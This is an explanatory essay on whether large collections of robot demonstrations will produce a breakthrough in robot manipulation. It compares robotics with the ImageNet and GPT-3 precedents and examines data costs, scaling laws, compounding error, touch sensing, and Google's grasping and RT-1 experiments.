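# Whether large robot datasets will produce a breakthrough in robot manipulation

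## The claim, and what large datasets did for vision and language

Robot manipulation means handling objects with a robot's arms, grippers or hands, such as lifting a part out of a bin, folding a shirt or closing a box. Many roboticists and companies claim that training on enough recordings of manipulation will give robots general skill at it, as training on large collections of text and images did for language and vision models. If they are right, most of the remaining work is to gather the recordings and train bigger neural networks on them. Critics answer that the comparison fails because no collection of robot recordings is comparable to the internet, and because physical tasks vary endlessly and a tiny error can ruin them. They expect robots to need hand-engineered methods and physical models too, at least for years to come.

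Generalist AI, a company that trains robot models, made the claim plainly in November 2025, when its *GEN-0 / Embodied Foundation Models That Scale with Physical Interaction* announced models whose capabilities "predictably scale with physical interaction data". Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at UC Berkeley and co-founder of a package-sorting company, accepts in *Closing the 100,000 Year "Data Gap" in Robotics* (2025) that training on data will eventually produce general-purpose robots, and disputes only the date. Aude Billard of EPFL has a deeper objection. In MIT CSAIL's *MIT roboticists debate the future of robotics*, she argues that robotics differs fundamentally from vision and language because real-world data is scarce and tasks vary infinitely. Both sides are arguing about the precedent set by vision and language, so the details of that precedent matter.

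### ImageNet and GPT-3

ImageNet is a collection of photographs that people labelled by hand with the objects in them. By August 2014 it held 14,197,122 images in 21,841 categories, according to *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge* (Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues, 2014). From 2010 a yearly competition used a subset with 1,000 categories and about 1.2 million training images. A program could make five guesses for each test photograph, and it scored an error if none was right. The best entry had an error rate of 28.2% in 2010 and 25.8% in 2011. In 2012 Alex Krizhevsky, Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto entered a deep neural network and reached 16.4%, while the runner-up managed 26.2%. A year later the vast majority of entrants used networks of the same kind. The best error rate fell to 6.7% in 2014, 3.57% in 2015 and 2.25% in 2017, when the organisers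 retired the classification contest. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (2026), which reports these later results, puts a trained person's error rate on the task at about 5%.

Data deserves about half the credit for this result, though people usually retell it as a victory for data alone. The competition's data had been available since 2010. *ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks*, the Toronto group's own paper, reports 18.9% error for a network trained and tested on the 2010 images, compared with 28.2% for the 2010 winner. The new method therefore cut the error by about nine points on existing data. Extra images from the wider ImageNet collection improved the 2012 entry much less, from 16.4% to 15.3%. The dataset still mattered, because the network had 60 million parameters (the adjustable numbers inside it) and would very likely have memorised a training set of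 only a few thousand photographs. But the breakthrough also required a method that could use the data and a common test on which everyone could see the improvement.

Language models could then be trained without hand labelling, because the text itself supplies the correct answers. The model predicts the next token, which is a word or a piece of one, from the text before it, and the trainer compares the prediction with the token that really came next. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) describes GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, trained this way on 300 billion tokens that came mostly from the web. Earlier language models typically needed further training for each new task, on thousands to hundreds of thousands of examples. Brown and colleagues tested GPT-3 without further training, giving it a written instruction and sometimes a few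 worked examples.

They called the instruction-only case zero-shot. (Roboticists use the term for a trial on any task, object, place or robot that the model wasn't specifically trained on.) The results were impressive but uneven. On TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, GPT-3 scored 64.3% zero-shot, ahead of the 60.5% scored by a rival model trained specifically for question answering. On Natural Questions, another question set, GPT-3 scored 14.6% and the same rival scored 36.6%.

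Vedder's *The End of Robot Learning and The Last Research Agenda* offers a good explanation of why more text kept helping. Once engineers had removed duplicates, almost every new web page contained something new to the model, even if only a new kind of typo. A dataset can also grow without gaining variety, as it would with ten thousand recordings of one robot folding one shirt on one table.

### Predicting the gain from more data

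Brown and colleagues also had a reason to expect that size would pay. Earlier in 2020, Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues (2020), in *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models*, had trained a long series of language models, varying the data from 22 million to 23 billion tokens and the model size from 768 parameters to 1.5 billion. They measured loss, a score for prediction error that is high when the model gave little probability to the token that really came next. Loss fell along a smooth curve. Where data were the limiting factor, the curve was

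$$L(D) = \left(\frac{D_c}{D}\right)^{0.095}$$

with $D$ the number of training tokens and $D_c$ a constant fitted to the measurements. A formula of this sort, fitted to past training runs and used to forecast the next one, is a scaling law. Kaplan and colleagues found similar laws for model size (exponent 0.076) and for computation (0.050).

Because the exponents are small, doubling the data lowers the loss by only about 6% (a factor of $2^{-0.095}$, or about 0.94), and halving the loss would take roughly 1,500 times as much data. Returns also diminish if the model or the dataset grows alone. An eightfold larger model needs about five times the data to avoid a penalty. But a laboratory could use the law to estimate how much a given budget would lower the loss, and the GPT-3 runs stayed close to the trend over a further hundredfold increase in computation.

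*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) treats scaling laws as local empirical fits, with slopes that differ between experimental regimes and a floor below which loss will not fall. These laws also predict loss rather than performance on real tasks. Brown and colleagues found that lower loss went with better scores on real tasks, but the same model scored 64.3% on one set of questions and 14.6% on another. Generalist AI has since fitted a law of the same form to its own manipulation data, where the gap between loss and task performance is probably wider still because of what a robot model learns to predict.

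### How a demonstration becomes training data

A demonstration is a recording of someone doing a task, with the camera images and the movements. The traditional way to make one is teleoperation, in which a person steers the robot through the task. In *How to Train Your Robot*, Potter (2026) explains how software splits the recording into moments and pairs the camera images and joint positions at each moment with the robot's next movement. A policy is a program, usually a neural network, that learns from these pairs to turn what the robot senses into its next movement. Training a policy to reproduce the demonstrator's movements in this way is called behavioural cloning.

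Take an arm with three joints reaching for a cup (the numbers are invented). At one moment the recording holds a camera image and joint angles of 40, 75 and 10 degrees. Over the next fraction of a second the person moved the joints by +2.0, −1.0 and +0.5 degrees. A half-trained policy receives the same image and the same angles and predicts +1.5, −1.0 and +1.5. It is off by −0.5, 0 and +1.0, so the squared error is 0.25 + 0 + 1.00 = 1.25. The training procedure adjusts the network's parameters slightly to shrink that number and goes on to another moment. If the recorder saves 30 moments a second, a 20-second reach yields 600 such examples. In the notation of *Attentive Feature Aggregation* (2025), lightly simplified, training minimises the average over all recorded moments of

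$$\left\lVert a_t - \pi_\theta(o_t, p_t) \right\rVert^2$$

where $o_t$ is the image, $p_t$ the joint readings, $a_t$ the recorded movement and $\pi_\theta$ the policy with parameters $\theta$. Designers vary the details. *Humanoid Factors* (2026), for instance, has the policy predict the next joint angles themselves instead of the change in them, so that small errors do not pile up as the robot adds one predicted step to another.

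*LeRobot* (2026), which presents an open-source library for robot learning, points out that behavioural cloning spares the designer from inventing a numerical reward for good behaviour and reduces the risk of letting a real robot learn by trial and error. Demonstrations, like text, already contain the answers a model is trained to predict, but someone has to produce them specifically for training. That makes robot data more like ImageNet's hand labels than GPT-3's web pages.

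*Scaling Trusted Autonomy* (2026) describes two known weaknesses of imitation that affect how much more data can help. The first is drift, in which a small early mistake can put the robot in a position the demonstrator rarely visited, where the policy has few examples to follow and is more likely to make another mistake. The second is averaging. Suppose half the demonstrators pass an obstacle by swinging 10 degrees left and half by swinging 10 degrees right. A policy that always predicts left has squared errors of 0 and 400, an average of 200. A policy that predicts straight ahead has an error of 100 every time, so minimizing squared error favors driving into the obstacle. More recordings of the same two habits would not help. Newer policies avoid this problem by learning a range of possible movement sequences and picking one. They execute a short part of that sequence, then check the cameras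 again.

A policy can have a low average prediction error and still fail at a task, for example by knocking over a cup. The decisive measure is the success rate, the share of attempts that complete the whole task.

The recorded numbers also depend on the robot's embodiment, meaning its particular body with its own joints, gripper and cameras. This complication has no close parallel in text. Turning the third joint by 2 degrees moves the hand differently on different arms, and may mean nothing on a robot with a different layout.

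Much recent work tries to combine web data and robot demonstrations in a vision-language-action model, or VLA. Engineers first train the model on images and text, then train it further to output robot movements. *Principles of Robot Autonomy* (Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues, 2026) lists VLAs among the prominent examples of systems that learn to map sensor readings directly to actions. The hope is that the model will learn from web data what a mug is, and from demonstrations how to pick one up.

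### A strong claim and a weak one

"Data will solve manipulation" can mean two things. The strong claim is that robot demonstrations alone will suffice, so that a large policy trained to imitate enough of them will acquire general skill. The weak claim is that demonstrations are the main thing still needed besides web data. This allows for starting with a model trained on internet text and images and finishing with reinforcement learning, in which the policy practises and training favours whatever succeeds.

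Few people seem to defend the strong claim in full. Generalist AI comes close, since it trains its models from scratch on physical interaction. But its April 2026 account of a later model, GEN-1, lists reinforcement learning and human guidance among the ingredients, and the base model's recordings come from people wearing sensors, not from robots. In his 2025 essay *Maybe Data Really is All You Need*, the roboticist Chris Paxton argues that data will solve robotics "eventually", but he expects human collection to reach its limits and robots to then gather their own experience.

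Vedder expects robot learning to go the way of language models, but he rejects the strong claim because language models did not stop at imitation. Models like the early ChatGPT were confidently wrong too often, and he says most training computation now goes into reinforcement learning. He concludes that imitating demonstrations, followed by more supervised training, will not be enough for robots either. His reading of the history seems right, which leaves the weak claim as the one to test most carefully. Even that claim would be in doubt if a model with very little robot data handled objects as well as models with a great deal of it.

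### Four tests of a breakthrough

People use the term "GPT moment" for robots so loosely that almost any good video could be taken as evidence of one. Judging the evidence from 2015 onward therefore requires some fixed tests.

A breakthrough should show up first as zero-shot performance on new objects, in new places and on new tasks, in rising order of difficulty. A policy that grasps an unfamiliar mug in a familiar laboratory is useful, but it falls short of what GPT-3 did with unfamiliar questions. Paxton (2026), in *In-Context Learning Results Hint at a “GPT Moment” for Robotics*, sets the bar a little lower, requiring that a robot perform a task without retraining after a person with no robotics training shows it one example. This one-shot learning is a reasonable milestone because a single demonstration can specify details that a written instruction leaves out. Generalist AI's *GEN-1.5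 Embodied Foundation Models are One-Shot Learners* reports both zero-shot and one-shot abilities, for tasks it describes as simple and short.

More data should also bring predictable gains. A curve fitted to existing results is weak evidence of this. A forecast would be stronger evidence if it held for a dataset larger than any used in the fit, and for success rates on physical robots as well as prediction error.

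If every new arm or gripper needs its own huge collection of demonstrations, the large dataset has not done for robots what pretraining, the broad first stage of training, did for language. Generalist AI reports using about one hour of robot data for each of its GEN-1 results, which covers both the new task and the new body. An hour of data is easy to collect, but several hundred hours for each robot and task would not be.

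The last test is whether a robot is reliable enough to work unattended. A success rate that sounds high can still mean frequent failures. A robot that folds a box every 12 seconds makes 300 attempts an hour. At a 99% success rate, it fails three times an hour, so somebody has to be nearby. At 99.9%, it fails about once every three hours and twenty minutes. Some businesses can accept the lower rate. Goldberg says his company's sorting machines drop a package a few times an hour, and people help out when they do. A robot carrying glasses in a private kitchen would need to do much better. GPT-3 would have failed this test too, but people still found uses for it because a reader can throw away a bad paragraph.

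## How robot data differ from text and images

### No stock to scrape

OpenAI trained GPT-3 on text that people had already written for other reasons. Potter cites a 2024 estimate by the research group Epoch AI that about 300 trillion tokens of good, accessible text exist, a thousand times what GPT-3 used. The largest models now train on tens of trillions of tokens. Robotics has no comparable stock of data. Thousands of industrial arms work around the clock, but most of them repeat a single welding or painting task, and as Goldberg observes, their owners save little of the data.

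People have to record robot data, so the supply grows only as fast as the number of operators and the amount of equipment. Teleoperation needs a robot, a control rig, a staged scene and a trained operator for the whole session. *HumanScale* (2026) puts even a low-cost station at about $20,000. One operator cannot run several robots at once. AgiBot, a Chinese robot maker, has 200 machines at its data factory and at least one collector for each, according to the newsletter article *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*.

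If a scaling law implies that halving a model's loss takes 1,500 times as much data, a robot laboratory would need 1,500 times as many operator hours, whereas a language laboratory can get much of the extra data by downloading more of the web.

### Video without movements or forces

Behavioural cloning requires each image to be paired with the movement that followed. The web has plenty of videos of people cooking, folding laundry and stacking cups, and Goldberg puts YouTube at about 35,000 years of video, but such footage supplies only the images. Captioned pictures are even less like robot data. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that they lack robot states, commands, forces and timing.

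Engineers can try to recover the movements by estimating where the hands are in each frame. Fu (2026), in *Towards Efficient and Scalable Robot Learning*, warns that these estimates are much noisier than a robot's own joint readings, and that a human hand differs from a two-fingered gripper in shape and motion. Forces are harder to recover, since a hand lifting a full glass looks much the same whether the fingers press hard or only just hard enough. Goldberg thinks this imprecision makes video unreliable for robot learning, because an error of less than a millimetre can make a robot drop a glass of water.

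The obstacle looks smaller now than when he wrote that in 2025, because researchers have since had some success with egocentric video, filmed from people's heads or chests while they work. But Karl Pertsch, who helped organise a large pooled robot dataset, told Davison in *The data gap that's holding back robotics* that human data is no "silver bullet", because models will still need a lot of robot data to learn the details of fine control.

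### Recordings that fit one body

Robot recordings become less useful as hardware changes, whereas a web page is as useful to next year's language model as to this year's. New robots come out every year, and Fu expects that getting each one working will almost always require more teleoperation on that robot. *A Survey on Vision-Language-Action Models* (2025) adds that existing recordings are scattered across many embodiments and hard to share or reuse, so any one robot has less usable data than the total suggests. In the worst case, the field would have to rebuild its dataset for every generation of robots.

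Some knowledge does carry over between robots. Pertsch told Davison about a robot that picked up a Coke can after training that included other robots' recordings of Coke cans, although its own data contained none. Knowledge of what to pick up seems to transfer more easily than knowledge of exactly how to move. People can also record demonstrations without a robot, using a handheld gripper fitted with sensors. Fu considers these data much easier to scale and to move between robots, though their cost still rises with every hour of collection.

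### Touch

Most robot datasets contain images, joint positions and a written instruction, but no record of touch. In 2025 Rodney Brooks, a roboticist who co-founded iRobot, criticised companies that hoped to teach humanoid robots dexterity with videos of human hands. His main objection was that hands rely on touch, which the videos do not record. He added that speech recognition and image labelling had benefited from decades of work on capturing sound and pictures in a form suited to human hearing and sight, while engineers had no comparable body of work on touch.

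Goldberg, a friend of Brooks who shares many of his doubts, says in The Investor's Podcast's *The Real Robotics Timeline w/ Ken Goldberg* (2025) that a human hand has about 15,000 sensors, with more in the joints. Someone tying a shoelace can feel the lace begin to slip, while the lace and the fingertip both change shape under the pressure. Goldberg says no robot can feel this and nobody can simulate it accurately. If success depends on a quantity that nobody recorded, collecting more data of the same kind will not supply it.

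Goldberg also gives the best reply, which is that for many years surgeons sewed up wounds and took out gallbladders using robots that gave them no sense of touch. They worked with very simple grippers and inferred the forces by watching how the tissue deformed. He takes this as evidence that cameras might be enough, though he calls the idea "just a hypothesis" and says that interpreting such images is extremely difficult.

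In Brooks's favor, surgeons have spent their lives feeling soft things before they learn to judge them by eye.

The operations show that the pictures contain enough information for a person with that experience. It is an open question whether a network trained without touch data can learn to interpret them the same way. The camera also has to see the contact. When Fu and collaborators built a robot to plug in USB connectors, the gripper hid the part it was holding, so they used a touch sensor on one jaw to determine how the connector was positioned and a camera to guide it into the socket. The robot succeeded in all 45 attempts.

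A few groups have recorded touch at some scale. Davison describes RH20T, a collection of more than 110,000 robot sequences across about 150 tasks, which includes force, touch and sound as well as images. Brooks's argument is therefore stronger against learning from video alone than against learning from data in general.

The lack of touch also makes the demonstrations worse. According to The Robot Report, teleoperators often can't feel what the robot is holding or judge depth reliably, so they move slowly and overcorrect. A policy trained to copy them learns those habits too.

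### Repetition

At a training ground in Shandong, collectors repeat a single action sequence more than a thousand times in one scenario, according to *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs*. At an AgiBot station that imitates a drinks shop, staff moved the items before every take and changed the style of cup and bag after every ten takes. This variation teaches a policy to handle a cup in a new position, but not to do a different task such as laundry. *Data Pyramid for Embodied Manipulation* (2026) describes the same problem in robot recordings generally, which usually cover a limited set of places, objects and tasks.

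Data factories also discard valuable recordings of failed attempts. The Shandong collectors have a daily quota of effective time, and failed takes don't count towards it, so they redo them. The finished dataset is full of clean successes and has few examples of a robot recovering when something goes wrong.

### How small errors accumulate

The missing recoveries would help a policy to cope with drift, in which one small mistake leads to others. Stéphane Ross and Drew Bagnell gave the classical analysis in 2010. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of a wrong movement in the kind of situation the demonstrator met, and let $T$ be the number of movements in the task. In the worst case, one mistake takes the robot somewhere so unfamiliar that it gets every remaining movement wrong. There are $T$ occasions for that first mistake, and each can cost up to $T$ movements, so the expected number of extra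 mistakes is at most about

$$\varepsilon T^2$$

If the training data also cover the situations that the policy's own mistakes lead to, it can recover, and the bound falls to about

$$\varepsilon T$$

multiplied by a constant that depends on how costly one mistake is to put right.

If $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $T = 100$, the first bound is 100 mistakes and the second, with the constant set to one, is one mistake. The first bound is uninformative because the task has only 100 movements. Even in the worst case, where the robot never recovers from its first slip, it would make about 37 wrong movements on average and have a $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%, chance of making none. The difference between the bounds grows with longer tasks, since doubling $T$ quadruples the first and only doubles the second.

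Real policies often do better than the formula implies. If a gripper drifts two millimetres to the left, the camera view may still be close to one in the training data, and a varied dataset makes that more likely. More demonstrations also lower $\varepsilon$, but they don't change the square in the formula unless they include recoveries from errors.

The standard way to collect recoveries is DAgger, short for dataset aggregation. Engineers run the partly trained policy and let it make mistakes, and a person supplies the right movement for each situation it reached. The engineers then add these corrections to the data and train again. Vedder reports that robot laboratories now build their post-training on this method, but he doubts that people can keep supplying corrections for every new task until the robot is reliable.

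Predicting several movements at once can also lower the bound, because it reduces the number of decisions. If a policy plans ten movements at a time, a task of 100 movements takes only ten decisions. If the chance of a bad plan is still 1%, the bound is $0.01 \times 10^2$, or one bad plan, which means ten wrong movements instead of 100. However, ten movements are harder to predict than one. If the chance of a bad plan rises to 10%, the bound returns to 100 wrong movements. The robot also can't react to a cup that slips partway through a plan until the plan ends.

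Fu describes a related problem that more data will not fix. Most policies receive only the current camera image or a few recent ones, and two moments in a long task can look almost identical yet require different movements. Soup, for example, looks much the same just before and just after a cook salts it. A language model avoids this problem because its input includes the preceding text. A robot policy would need a longer memory to do the same.

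Accumulating error is not peculiar to robots. Vedder recalls that early chat models treated their own wrong answers as evidence in later turns.

### Testing takes physical trials

Researchers can measure a language model's loss on stored text as often as they like, but to measure a robot policy's success rate they have to run the robot, and someone has to put the objects back after each attempt. *PyRUA-DataFarm* (Zhang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations with policies trained on synthetic ones, using five two-armed tasks. The policies trained on teleoperated demonstrations succeeded in 84 of 100 physical attempts, and those trained on synthetic demonstrations succeeded in 93 of 100. Two equally good groups of policies would differ by at least that much about one time in twenty, so even 200 attempts left some doubt about which group was better.

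After the tablecloth was changed and coloured light was added, the teleoperation group fell from 84 successes to 46, while the synthetic group, whose training images varied more in appearance, still had 87. A success rate measured in one room may therefore be a poor guide to performance in another, and laboratories can't share a physical test kitchen as they can a set of test photographs.

High reliability is especially slow to establish. A policy that fails on average once in 100 attempts has a 37% chance of a perfect score over 100 trials. To show with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below one in 1,000, a laboratory needs about 3,000 consecutive successful attempts. At a minute each, that is 50 hours of testing for one task in one setting. Roboticists mostly can't find out whether an idea works as quickly as ImageNet's competitors could.

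### What an hour of teleoperation costs

Zhang and colleagues also give the best recent figures. They put the labour for an hour of teleoperated data in North America at $290, and cite a quote of $117 an hour for teleoperation in China. They are promoting a rival method, so they have some reason to choose high numbers, but other prices are broadly similar. *EgoMirror* (2026) cites commercial list prices of $1 to $3 for an episode of 15 to 30 seconds, or $120 to $720 an hour. *What a Robot-Hour Actually Costs* gives a Chinese market rate of 500 to 1,000 yuan an hour, roughly $70 to $140.

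Chinese collectors earn only 21 to 26 yuan an hour, so wages alone don't explain these prices. Most of a shift yields no usable data. The busy AgiBot drinks station produced about 36 minutes of recordings a day, and the newsletter estimates that the average robot in the building produced less than seven. Labour and the robot's depreciation come to between 740 and 890 yuan per usable hour at the drinks station's rate, and to about 4,000 or more at the building's average, which is well above the selling price. That average relies on press reports of the factory's total output, so it could be far off. *Synthesizing Dexterous Robot Demonstrations from Human Videos via Virtual Try-On* (2026) found similar waste on a small scale. Its teleoperation setup occupied two people and yielded about 14 minutes of demonstrations per person-hour.

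Synthetic data may eventually undercut these prices. In the system that Zhang and colleagues built, an AI coding agent rebuilds a task in simulation from one short recording of the real scene. The simulator supplies exact movements, and a video model turns its output into realistic footage. An hour of this data costs about $107, which is so far only a small saving over the Chinese quote. Policies trained on this data worked on real robots, including on tasks with deformable objects. Goldberg had called simulation notoriously unreliable for manipulation, because tiny errors in friction and contact ruin it. Five tasks are too few to refute him, but they are evidence that simulation can work for some manipulation tasks.

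### Goldberg's 100,000 years

Goldberg's estimate of the data gap starts with a person reading the text used to train a large language model. On The Investor's Podcast he assumes a reading speed of 238 words a minute and arrives at 100,000 years. That is about 877 million hours of reading without sleep, or 12.5 trillion words. At 1.3 tokens per word, the conversion used by Sawtell-Rickson (2026), in *The Scale of Robot Training*, it comes to some 16 trillion tokens, which fits the size of recent training sets. (In his written version, Goldberg counts images as well as text.)

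For comparison, he uses the largest robot dataset reported at the time, which held about one year of recordings. This matches a table in *PRIME-1*, where Satish, Mahler and Goldberg list 10,000 hours of data for π0, a model from the company Physical Intelligence. If robots kept producing one year of data per year, they would need 100,000 years to catch up.

The table below extends the comparison to two later models trained on 270,000 and 500,000 hours of manipulation. The last column shows what each total would cost at the Chinese teleoperation price, although much of this data came from cheaper methods.

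| Data | Hours | Years without a break | Times smaller than the text | Cost at $117 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| π0 | 10,000 | 1.1 | 88,000 | $1.2 million |
| 2025 model | 270,000 | 31 | 3,200 | $32 million |
| 2026 model | 500,000 | 57 | 1,750 | $59 million |
| Text for a large language model | 877 million | 100,000 | 1 | $103 billion |

Goldberg's estimate has already failed as a forecast because data collection sped up. Eleven more doublings of the amount of robot data would close a 1,750-fold gap. Goldberg said on The Investor's Podcast that he was "sort of exaggerating to make a point", and an abstract for his talk at MIT LIDS gives the gap as a ratio of 100,000 to one, without a date. His company already had about 22 years of recordings from package-sorting machines, and he proposes to close the gap by putting more robots to work.

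### Is an hour of reading like an hour of manipulation?

The ratio depends heavily on the unit. An hour of reading at Goldberg's speed covers about 18,600 tokens. *Being-H0.5* (2026) describes 14,000 hours of robot data containing 45.7 billion visual tokens, or about 3.3 million an hour. At that rate, 500,000 hours would hold 1.6 trillion tokens, which is five times the training set of GPT-3 and a tenth of the 16 trillion in Goldberg's comparison. But treating visual and text tokens as equivalent can't be right either, since most of those visual tokens show the same table a fraction of a second later. *robot [ roh-bot ] (noun)* (2024) notes that language researchers want to know where to get more tokens, while roboticists want to extract fewer from their video.

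*How can we get enough data to train a robot GPT?* tries to allow for this by counting one useful token per frame, at ten frames a second. A single robot would then need more than 6,000 years of continuous work to collect 2 trillion useful tokens, the size of the training set for the language model Llama 2. A generous allowance for idle time raises this to 70,000 years. The essay then divides by 1,000 robots, by ten for simulation and by ten again for human video, and gets 0.7 years. Each factor is a guess, and according to the essay, the savings may not multiply if the hard part is contact between the gripper and the object. Still, the calculation shows how easily reasonable assumptions can bring the collection time down to a feasible length.

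Teleoperated hours may also contain less activity than their length suggests. *Toward Humanoid Robots in Construction* (2026) timed people doing two tasks by hand and then through a humanoid robot. Carrying a tool to a bin took 4 seconds by hand and 72 through the robot, and a painting task took 47 seconds by hand and 149 through the robot. At those rates, an hour of recordings holds about three to twenty minutes of ordinary human work. There is no agreed way to convert hours of reading into hours of manipulation, so the ratio between them gives only a loose sense of scale.

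The comparison also leaves out what a VLA's base model has already learned from the web. In experiments with Physical Intelligence's π0.5, which *Physical AI* summarises, training without the web data made little difference on familiar tasks in mock homes, but the robot did worse with categories of object it had not seen. Web data seems to help a robot recognise objects, which it would otherwise need a great many demonstrations to learn.

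Pretraining on images and text from the web doesn't teach a robot to move. Physical Intelligence tried a set of challenge tasks proposed by the roboticist Benjie Holson, collecting under nine hours of data for most of them. When it started from π0.6, a model already trained on robot data, the robot succeeded 52% of the time on average. When it started from a standard model trained on images and text, the robot completed none of the tasks and got 9% of the way through them on average. So web pretraining could not replace robot pretraining here. But the robot data behind the 52% must have been a tiny fraction of Goldberg's 100,000 years, so it is hard to treat that figure as a threshold robots must reach before they become useful.

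## 2015 to 2022: what companies collected and what it produced

Google avoided most of the cost of teleoperation in its first large data collections by letting robots practise alone. Simple sensors can register whether a gripper has picked something up, so a robot can try a grasp, record the result and try again. This method only worked for tasks that a clumsy robot sometimes completes by accident. Google later paid people to demonstrate tasks, but only in a few kitchens.

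### Learning to grasp by trial and error

Levine, Pastor and colleagues ran 6 to 14 robot arms at Google for two months and collected about 800,000 grasp attempts for *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (2016). Each arm had a two-fingered gripper, a camera looking over its shoulder and a metal bin of household and office objects. Staff only had to switch the robots on and change the objects. Alex Krizhevsky, whose network had won the ImageNet contest in 2012, was one of the paper's four authors.

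At first the arms moved at random and closed their grippers, picking something up 10% to 30% of the time. The software counted a success if the fingers had not closed fully, or if photographs taken before and after the gripper opened showed that something had fallen into the bin. A neural network learned from these results to estimate the chance that a proposed movement, followed by closing the gripper, would catch an object. A program then generated 64 possible movements, kept the six with the best estimates, and generated 64 more like them, for three rounds in all. The program chose a new movement two to five times a second, so the arm could correct its course on the way down.

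The robot failed on 17.5% of its first 30 attempts to grasp unfamiliar objects from a bin. A hand-engineered system with a depth camera failed on 50.8%. A network trained on the same data failed on 33.7% when it chose its grasp from a single picture and then moved without further camera input, so much of the robot's success was due to the method, as with ImageNet.

Levine and colleagues also tested networks trained on roughly the first eighth, quarter and half of the attempts, and these failed 47.5%, 36.7% and 25.0% of the time. The first doubling of the data cut failures by 23% and the second by 32%. These reductions aren't directly comparable with the much smaller 6% per doubling in the language scaling law, which measures loss rather than failure rate. The later attempts were also better data, because the robots were by then succeeding about 70% of the time, so the gains may not come from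 quantity alone. Each failure rate is based on 120 test attempts. Even so, the results are early evidence that more data steadily improves performance on physical robots when the task stays the same.

The task stayed the same. Levine and colleagues expected their network to do badly on substantially different robots. They also expected it to do badly on shelves or in narrow cubbies, because every training grasp had been on a flat surface. Levine (2016), in *Deep Learning for Robots*, puts the whole collection at about 3,000 robot-hours.

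Two years later Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues (2018), in *QT-Opt*, got better results from fewer attempts. Seven arms made 580,000 attempts over four months, or about 800 robot-hours, with around 1,000 different objects. The 2016 network had judged a movement by whether closing the gripper at the end of it would work. QT-Opt used reinforcement learning to judge a movement by what it made possible later. If the robot makes movement $a$ in situation $s$ and ends up in situation $s'$, training pushes the value $Q$ of that movement towards

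$$r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a')$$

Here $r$ is the immediate reward, which was 1 for a finished grasp and −0.05 for every step before it. The second term is the value of the best next movement, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose a block is wedged among others, and grabbing it directly has a value of 0.5. Pushing it clear earns nothing at once, but leads to a scene where the best next movement is worth 0.9. With $\gamma$ at 0.9, pushing is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.76, so the robot pushes first. (I.e. the values are invented, but the real robots did learn to separate blocks and to knock over a ketchup bottle before picking it up.)

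QT-Opt succeeded in 96% of grasps on unfamiliar objects, compared with 78% for the 2016 method. Increasing its training data from 320,000 stored attempts to 580,000 raised its success rate from 78% to 87%. Another 28,000 attempts, made by the newest policy while it was still training, raised the rate to 96%, the same nine-point gain as from the previous 260,000. Those attempts gave the policy data on the results of its own current mistakes, much as DAgger's corrections do.

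### More tasks at the same bins

Google then tried to use the same robot practice for several tasks. Kalashnikov, Varley and colleagues (2021), in *MT-Opt*, trained one policy to do 12 tasks with plastic food, such as lifting a carrot or placing an item on one section of a divided plate. Google Research (2021) counted more than 800,000 attempts, and Google Research's *Multi-Task Robotic Reinforcement Learning at Scale* reports 9,600 robot-hours, from seven robots running for 57 days. The policy lifted an arbitrary object 89% of the time, but its success rate averaged 58% over the 12 tasks and was 29% on the worst.

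Training on the tasks together improved performance. A policy trained on all 12 tasks placed objects successfully 85% of the time, compared with 63% for one that used the same recordings but trained only on general lifting and placing. Kalashnikov and colleagues then added two tasks involving cloth, with less than a day of new practice. The policy covered an object with a cloth in 44% of attempts, compared with 5% for a policy trained without the older data. Another 6,000 attempts raised the success rate to 79%. The older data helped with new tasks, much as pretraining does for language models, but on a small scale and with the same arms and the same sort of bin.

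Failed attempts turned out to be valuable too. A policy trained to lift a plastic sausage from 12,000 successes and 4,600 failures succeeded 3% of the time. The 12-task policy had the same successes plus a large stock of failures from other tasks, including good grasps of the wrong object, and it reached 39%. Some of that gain may come from training on other tasks at once. But it suggests that data factories lose something when they throw failed takes away, at least if they mean to use reinforcement learning. (Behavioural cloning has no direct use for a failure.)

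Herzog, Rao and colleagues (2023), in *Deep RL at Scale*, took this approach out of the laboratory. Over 24 months, they used 23 one-armed wheeled robots from Everyday Robots, an Alphabet company, to sort rubbish in three office buildings. The training set held 9,527 hours of experience, most of it from a "robot classroom" where 20 robots at 20 waste stations made 540,000 attempts in four months. The offices supplied only 32,500 attempts, partly because the pandemic had emptied them.

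In test scenes modelled on the offices, the final policy moved 84% of misplaced objects to the right bin. Moving to a new room made little difference, as the robots succeeded about 93% of the time in both the classroom and the offices when staff set up the same scene in each. The robots had more trouble with new kinds of rubbish. They cut the weight of misplaced waste by 53% and 52% in two quiet periods, but by 39% after more office workers returned and brought more varied waste.

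Herzog and colleagues also removed parts of the system to see what each had contributed. A policy trained only in simulation sorted 67% of the objects, so thousands of hours of real practice added 17 points. A policy with all the practice but without the vision system, which marked objects in the wrong bin, sorted 59%, so the vision system added about 25 points. Its developers had pretrained it on ImageNet and then on 30,000 labelled pictures of rubbish. For this job, training on ordinary images helped at least as much as the robots' own practice.

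### RT-1

For *RT-1*, Brohan, Brown and colleagues (2022) collected about 130,000 human demonstrations with 13 Everyday Robots machines over 17 months, and used behavioural cloning to train a single policy on all of them. They recorded most of the demonstrations at mock counters modelled on a real office kitchen. The policy received a written instruction and the six latest camera images, and chose a new movement of the arm or wheels three times a second.

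RT-1 could follow 744 instructions, but the paper's list shows that 713 of them involved picking up, moving or putting down objects, such as "pick iced tea can". The rest included opening and closing drawers, standing bottles upright and knocking them over.

RT-1 succeeded 97% of the time on instructions from its training set and 76% of the time on 21 new instructions. The new instructions combined familiar actions and objects in new ways, so the robot might have to pick up an apple after seeing apples only in other tasks. RT-1 succeeded 83% of the time with extra clutter and 59% of the time in new kitchens or on new counter surfaces. In the hardest trials in a real kitchen, with new objects or objects in unfamiliar places such as beside a sink, it succeeded half the time. Two older designs trained on the same demonstrations succeeded 52% and 19% of the time on the new instructions, so here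 too the result depended on the model as well as the data.

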